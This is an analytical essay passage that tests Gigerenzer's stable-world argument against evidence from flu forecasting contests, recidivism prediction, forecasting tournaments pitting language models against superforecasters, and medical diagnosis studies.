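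Gigerenzer describes another test that compared the recency rule with a neural network, two kinds of regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. None of them beat the rule at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network was best at three to four weeks. In a test from the period when COVID-19 disrupted the usual flu seasons, the best of the models was the simplest, exponential smoothing, which is an average that gives recent weeks more weight.

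The largest contest is FluSight, in which the CDC collects weekly forecasts from about 30 academic and industry teams. It combines them by taking the middle forecast, with no extra weight for teams that have done well. The organisers compare all the forecasts, including the combined one, with a baseline described in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The baseline is in effect the recency rule, since it starts from the previous week's count and adds a margin of error based on the size of past weekly changes.

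The combined forecast beat this baseline in all three seasons that Frutos and colleagues studied. The table gives the average error in forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for flu nationwide.

| Season | Combined forecast | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3,931 | 4,649 | 15% |
| 2023–24 | 2,890 | 3,369 | 14% |
| 2024–25 | 4,103 | 6,698 | 39% |

The recency rule fell furthest behind in the last season, which was also the most turbulent, with several peaks and rapid changes. On a simple reading of the stable-world principle, it should have done relatively well that year. Repeating the latest count works well after a sudden jump to a new level, but during a long climb the forecast is too low every week. These averages cover forecasts from the current week to three weeks ahead, so they don't show that the combined forecast would win for the current week alone.

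Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second, including the combined forecast both times. The successful models included a random forest but also a basic regression on past values. Rapid change hurt the combined forecast too. Its 95% ranges should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but for one week in November 2022 only 29% of its one-week-ahead ranges did.

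The way the CDC combines forecasts gives Gigerenzer some support. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. In 2022–23, the national forecasts that used this weighted average scored worse than the median forecast, and even worse than the baseline. In 2024–25, the same method beat the median. Since recent success was not a reliable guide from season to season, the CDC can't know beforehand whether the extra complexity will improve the forecasts.

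In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, which Behavioral Scientist excerpted from his 2022 book, Gigerenzer anticipates the reply that algorithms have improved since 2015. He says the principle applies to every algorithm that uses the past to predict "an indeterminable future". The later flu results support only a narrower claim. A model that relies on old patterns can fail badly when the world changes, but a complex system that keeps taking in new counts can outperform the recency rule.

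### Predicting who will reoffend

People did take part in the contest involving COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. The questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, which compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and guessed whether each would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

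Gigerenzer rightly cites the study as evidence against COMPAS, because a court gains little from a secret program with 137 questions if two facts predict just as well. But the study doesn't show that people predict better than formulas, and its design helped the people. They saw only a few facts, all of them useful, and learned after every guess whether they had been right.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then varied these conditions, using 645 participants and four sets of cases. On the original cases they got nearly the same result, 64% for people with feedback and 65% for COMPAS. On the other three sets, people did worse than the algorithms.

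Feedback mattered most when reoffending was rare. In one set of defendants, the police had rearrested only 11% for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%. The researchers had repeatedly told the participants the overall rate, but the participants still expected far too much crime. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time.

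A fairer test is whether people can tell riskier defendants from safer ones. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more risk factors for each defendant, such as drinking and employment, but no feedback. The researchers then looked at the half of the cases that each method ranked as riskiest. In a set of people on probation, the participants' riskiest half contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, where chance would give 50%. A standard checklist called the LSI-R captured 74%, and the researchers' own regression captured 80%. In another set the gap was smaller, with 57% for people, 62% for the checklist and 66% for the regression.

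With only a few facts, people ranked defendants about as well as the models did. Extra facts improved the regression's rankings but hardly helped people. This partly supports Gigerenzer's view that people do well with little information. But here the extra facts were useful, so ignoring them was a handicap.

None of these participants were judges. Judges know the law and may see the defendant in person, but they seldom learn what happens to the people they release. Lin and colleagues suggest recording judges' estimates and telling them the outcomes, which should at least correct a tendency to expect too much crime. That would be one way to follow Gigerenzer's advice in Behavioral Scientist to train the experts.

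Yet Gigerenzer also praises an algorithm that did better than judges. Jongbin Jung and colleagues developed it from 165,000 court cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial. They started with 64 facts about each case, kept the most useful ones, fitted a regression and rounded its weights to small whole numbers. Only two facts survived:

| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
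|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |

The judge adds the points and releases anyone who scores below 3.5. A 25-year-old with a clean record scores 2 and goes home, while a 19-year-old who has missed one hearing scores 5 and has to post bail. According to Gigerenzer, this rule matched machine-learning models that used all 64 facts and outperformed the judges. The comparison with judges is uncertain because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have turned up. Even so, the rule's performance is hard to reconcile with a general warning against algorithms in criminal justice. Gigerenzer seems to object specifically to complex and secret ones.

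### "Psychological AI"

Gigerenzer prefers an approach he calls "psychological AI", which builds algorithms from the heuristics people use. He traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who wanted to study how experts such as chess masters think and program computers to do the same. In 1958 Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but mainly by fast calculation. Gigerenzer thinks Simon chose the wrong kind of problem, because chess is stable and calculation works well there. He would use human heuristics for unstable problems instead.

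Simple rules have matched or beaten more complex methods in several tests. The nine-month rule for spotting inactive customers is one of a family of rules that use only how recently something happened. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a test on 60 data sets, covering shopping, hospital admissions and terrorist attacks, in which such a rule predicted repeat events more accurately than random forests. In another test, on 27 retail businesses, such a rule tied with random forests. Jung's method of rounding the weights did as well as ordinary regression on 21 other data sets, using at most five facts each time. Gigerenzer also cites a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones.

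Gigerenzer helped run some of these tests, so more tests by other groups would be useful. A rule with a strong record can also fail. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praised a checklist by the historian Allan Lichtman for correctly predicting every American presidential election since 1984, but in 2024 it predicted a win for Kamala Harris, who lost.

The psychology may matter less than the name suggests. Forecasters have long used the recency rule as a benchmark, which they call the "naïve forecast". Gigerenzer links the rounding method to experiments in which people remembered rounded numbers better than exact ones, but that doesn't explain why rounded weights should predict well. A likelier reason is that rounding removes precision the data never supported, which lowers variance. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues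 (2022) also accept hybrids, such as adding part of the latest weekly change to last week's figure. For flu, this lowered the error only slightly, from about 0.20 points to 0.17 at best.

A simple rule does have the advantage that people can check it, which accuracy scores don't measure. A defendant can check and dispute the points in Jung's table, but not a secret formula. Gigerenzer therefore wants designers to try a transparent rule first and add complexity only if it makes predictions substantially better.

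But psychological AI is still AI, and a computer applied the heuristics in the flu and retail contests, as it did with take-the-best. Those results support simple rules under uncertainty, but not unaided human judgment, which lost or tied in most of the contests that included it. Gigerenzer cites studies of firefighters and handball players whose first idea was usually good and who made more mistakes when they took longer to decide, but those studies compared fast human decisions with slow ones and didn't test either against an algorithm.

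## Does Gigerenzer's objection hold for current AI systems?

Gigerenzer developed his view of algorithms from programs like Google Flu Trends and COMPAS, each of which did a single job. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. People use the same model to write software, interpret symptoms or forecast elections. Gigerenzer doesn't think this changes much. "Large language models work by correlations between words; that's not understanding," he said on El Podcast (*Why AI Still Loses to Humans*). He accepts that AI does well at translation, as it does at chess, but "under uncertainty, it falters". He also discussed the limits of AI as a replacement for human intelligence on EconTalk (*In Defense of Intuition (with Gerd Gigerenzer)*, 2025), and the limits of language models in an unstable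 world on In Conversation with Nathalie Nahai (*Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*, 2026).

Even if language models understand nothing, that is no reason to expect them to predict badly. The recency rule that beat Google Flu Trends predicted well, and it involves no understanding of flu.

### Regression and superintelligence

Gigerenzer made a more general argument to Behavioral Scientist in 2022. He said that a deep neural network is "basically a sophisticated version of a regression technique", so it will never turn itself into a superintelligence. He compared it to a car, which would go faster with a million horsepower but would still be a car.

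The description is largely right. Regression chooses the weights in a formula so that its outputs come as close as possible to known answers. The first stage of training a language model does much the same with billions of weights, called θ here. It looks for weights that make this sum small:

−Σ log p_θ(next word | the words before it)

The sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to the words that really came next.

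But the conclusion doesn't follow. "Regression" describes how someone chose the weights and doesn't limit what the finished formula can do. Straight-line regression is limited because it can only fit straight lines. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights or that enough data exist. Gigerenzer would need an argument about training or data to reach his conclusion.

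Later stages of training also fit his description less well. Developers reward a model for solving problems, such as writing code that passes a test, and this can strengthen methods that appear nowhere in the original training text. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes doubting that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, then dropping that doubt once they were solving important open problems in mathematics.

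The car comparison assumes that more power brings only more of the same. One forecasting tournament offers a small test of this. Metaculus, a forecasting website, entered eight language models twice each, once at a standard setting and once at a setting that lets the model reason for longer. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. Extra computing therefore seems to have improved predictions of real events, although the pairs aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. This suggests that Gigerenzer's better argument is the stable-world principle, which concerns the world and the data rather than the name of the technique, but it is far from showing that superintelligence is coming.

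### Forecasting real events

Forecasting contests directly test whether algorithms predict human behaviour as badly as Gigerenzer claims. The human competitors are usually superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records at predicting world events.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in its training data. In the first round, expert forecasters beat the best language model. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's leading system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning a gap at least as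 large as the observed one would occur about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

Half of the benchmark consists of "dataset questions", which suit computers because they ask about series such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a great deal. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

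In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, when they mostly worked alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little judgment about novel events.

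A more serious problem is that the forecasters could see the market price. That price combines the judgments of many traders, so a system can score well by copying it. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that demonstrably beat the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market questions therefore can't show that either AI systems or superforecasters judge one-off events well on their own.

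Metaculus runs a cleaner contest, with human professionals taking part live. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, called bots, had to answer in the last hour and a half without seeing those forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions and combined their forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. It did the same for the professionals. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

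100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie. If the professionals had said 60% and the bots 50%, the bots would score about −18. The last column of the table converts the average scores back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
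| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In the newest results, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the lead of Metaculus's professionals over the bots was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' lead over language models as "a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026.

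Other recent evidence is mixed. De Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first, in the open Metaculus Cup in August. But Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average error score of 0.086 for its human forecasters and 0.101 for the betting market the day before the election. The forecasters would have led whichever way the undecided Alaska race went. No AI system took part, and 16 races on one night are a small sample, but people can apparently still improve on a market price. Papers in which language models beat superforecasters on questions already resolved deserve less weight because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns, the answers can leak into such tests, for example through a search engine.

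By Gigerenzer's own examples, elections, wars and company decisions belong to the unstable world, where he would expect the people to win, but they no longer clearly do. He could reply that the questions are more stable than they look. Most concern the next few weeks or months, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved to "no", which often means that little changed. A fair test would be to score separately the questions where events departed from past patterns. If the professionals lead on those, Gigerenzer's principle still holds, but more narrowly.

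Gigerenzer could also claim some of the credit. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time", which is a heuristic in his sense. In an abstract for CARTA's *Common Sense and AI*, he calls for a "fusion" of human heuristics with machine learning. In InterSpaces' *Robust Decision Heuristics for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he discusses the work of a research group that has been working on robust AI of this kind since September 2025. But the best bot with Metaculus's instruction came only 18th in the spring, and nobody has reported how it would have done without the instruction.

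Fresh information may set these systems apart from Flu Trends. A forecasting bot reads current news before it answers, much as the later flu models used each week's count.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Medicine is more stable than politics. Diseases change slowly, and doctors have written a great deal about them, so the stable-world principle implies that AI should do well in medicine.

Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctor or AI system started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming the disease. The researchers' system was right about 80% of the time, and 21 experienced doctors about 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing rare diseases and could not consult colleagues or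 reference works. The test shows little about how the system and doctors would compare on an ordinary day in a clinic.

Treatment decisions require weighing risks as well as recognising a disease. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 92 doctors were given five written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and they scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Experts graded the answers against a list of what a good answer should contain, so the trial doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

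Both results are compatible with Gigerenzer's principle. They fit less well with his conclusion that experts should be trained, because these doctors already had years of training.

### Stable tasks or checkable tasks?

How easily someone can check a result also helps predict where AI will succeed. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model during training for a correct proof or a working program, but have no such automatic test for a good research question.

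In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

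| Task | Stable? | Easy to check? | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Far ahead |
| Forecasting events in the coming months | No | Yes, after a wait | About level with the best |
| Treatment advice on written cases | Fairly | No, experts must grade it | About level with doctors using AI |
| Epoch AI's research work | Fairly | No, experts must grade it | Below staff standard |

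Chess is both stable and checkable, so it can't show which property better predicts how well AI performs. AI does well at forecasting, which is unstable but checkable. It falls short at Epoch's work, which is harder to check, even though nothing about that work is as unpredictable as an election. On both tasks, checkability predicts the result better than stability does.

Checkability is an imperfect guide. GPT-4 handled the treatment cases well even though they had no single right answer. Google Flu Trends failed even though the CDC published the correct figure every week, and instability explains that failure much better. Epoch is also a single organisation grading work by its own standards. Stability seems to matter most when nobody updates a model, and checkability seems to matter most for what developers can train a model to do.

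The difference also limits what we can conclude from the forecasting results. Tournament questions need a clear answer by a fixed date, while Good Judgment says its clients bring it emerging risks and problems with little data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI's accuracy on well-specified questions would carry over to vaguer, long-term ones.

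### Are language models free of noise?

In his 2017 remark, Kahneman assumed that an algorithm is free of noise. That was true of the formulas he had in mind, but a language model normally gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, found one interview in which Kahneman discussed language models, given to the Greek newspaper Kathimerini in May 2023. Kahneman said that earlier algorithms always answered the same question in the same way, and that ChatGPT does not but is still much less noisy than human judgment. Nič also cites an experiment by Sebastian Krügel in which ChatGPT sometimes advised sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it.

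A model can give different answers to the same request even when it is set to always pick the most likely word, which should remove the variation. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) gave a model at this setting the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. They differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. After Horace He rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

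Differently worded answers can express the same judgment, though. The first difference among He's texts was in Feynman's birthplace, given as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight, and both are correct. To test Kahneman's comparison, someone would have to run his noise audit by giving the same insurance files to several underwriters and several times to one model. It would also help to vary the phrasing of the files, since Nič notes that a chatbot's advice can shift with the style of the question.

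Even if the noise is large, users can easily reduce it by averaging several estimates. Metaculus has each of its bots forecast five times and combines the results. A model can produce five estimates in minutes, whereas five underwriters would each have to read the file. As with people, averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias. Adding weaker models can also make the combined forecast worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten. Kahneman's premise is therefore false for language models as people usually run them, but most of his argument still holds, since noise that a user can easily average away is a small handicap.

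### Replacing people or working with them

Kahneman told Cowen in 2018 that teams of chess grandmasters and programs had for a while been stronger than programs alone, but no longer were. He expected partnerships between people and machines to be temporary in many other fields too.

Experiments give Gigerenzer some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, all from before mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped when the people were stronger, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was stronger. Combinations did worse mainly on decisions and did better at creating things, such as text. In Goh and colleagues' newer trial, doctors using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, and not clearly worse.

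Whether a person can improve on an AI system's estimates depends on the gap in accuracy between them. Suppose their estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, with a mean squared error of h for the person and a for the AI. The average of the two estimates has an error of (a + h)/4, which is lower than the AI's own whenever h is less than 3a. If the AI's error is 100 and the person's is 200, averaging lowers the error to 75. If the person's is 400, averaging raises it to 125, and the AI does better alone, as it has long done in chess.

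Judging by tournament scores, AI has not made human forecasters redundant. When two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts helps unless they make exactly the same errors. This supports the position in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters and AI should be used together. But the gain shrinks if the two rely on the same sources. In a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment describes, an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. A person who reads the AI's forecast before making their own also loses independence.

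Jobs also involve more than one task. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes an August report on radiologists, whom a pioneering AI scientist once expected computers to replace. AI has changed their work considerably but has not replaced them.
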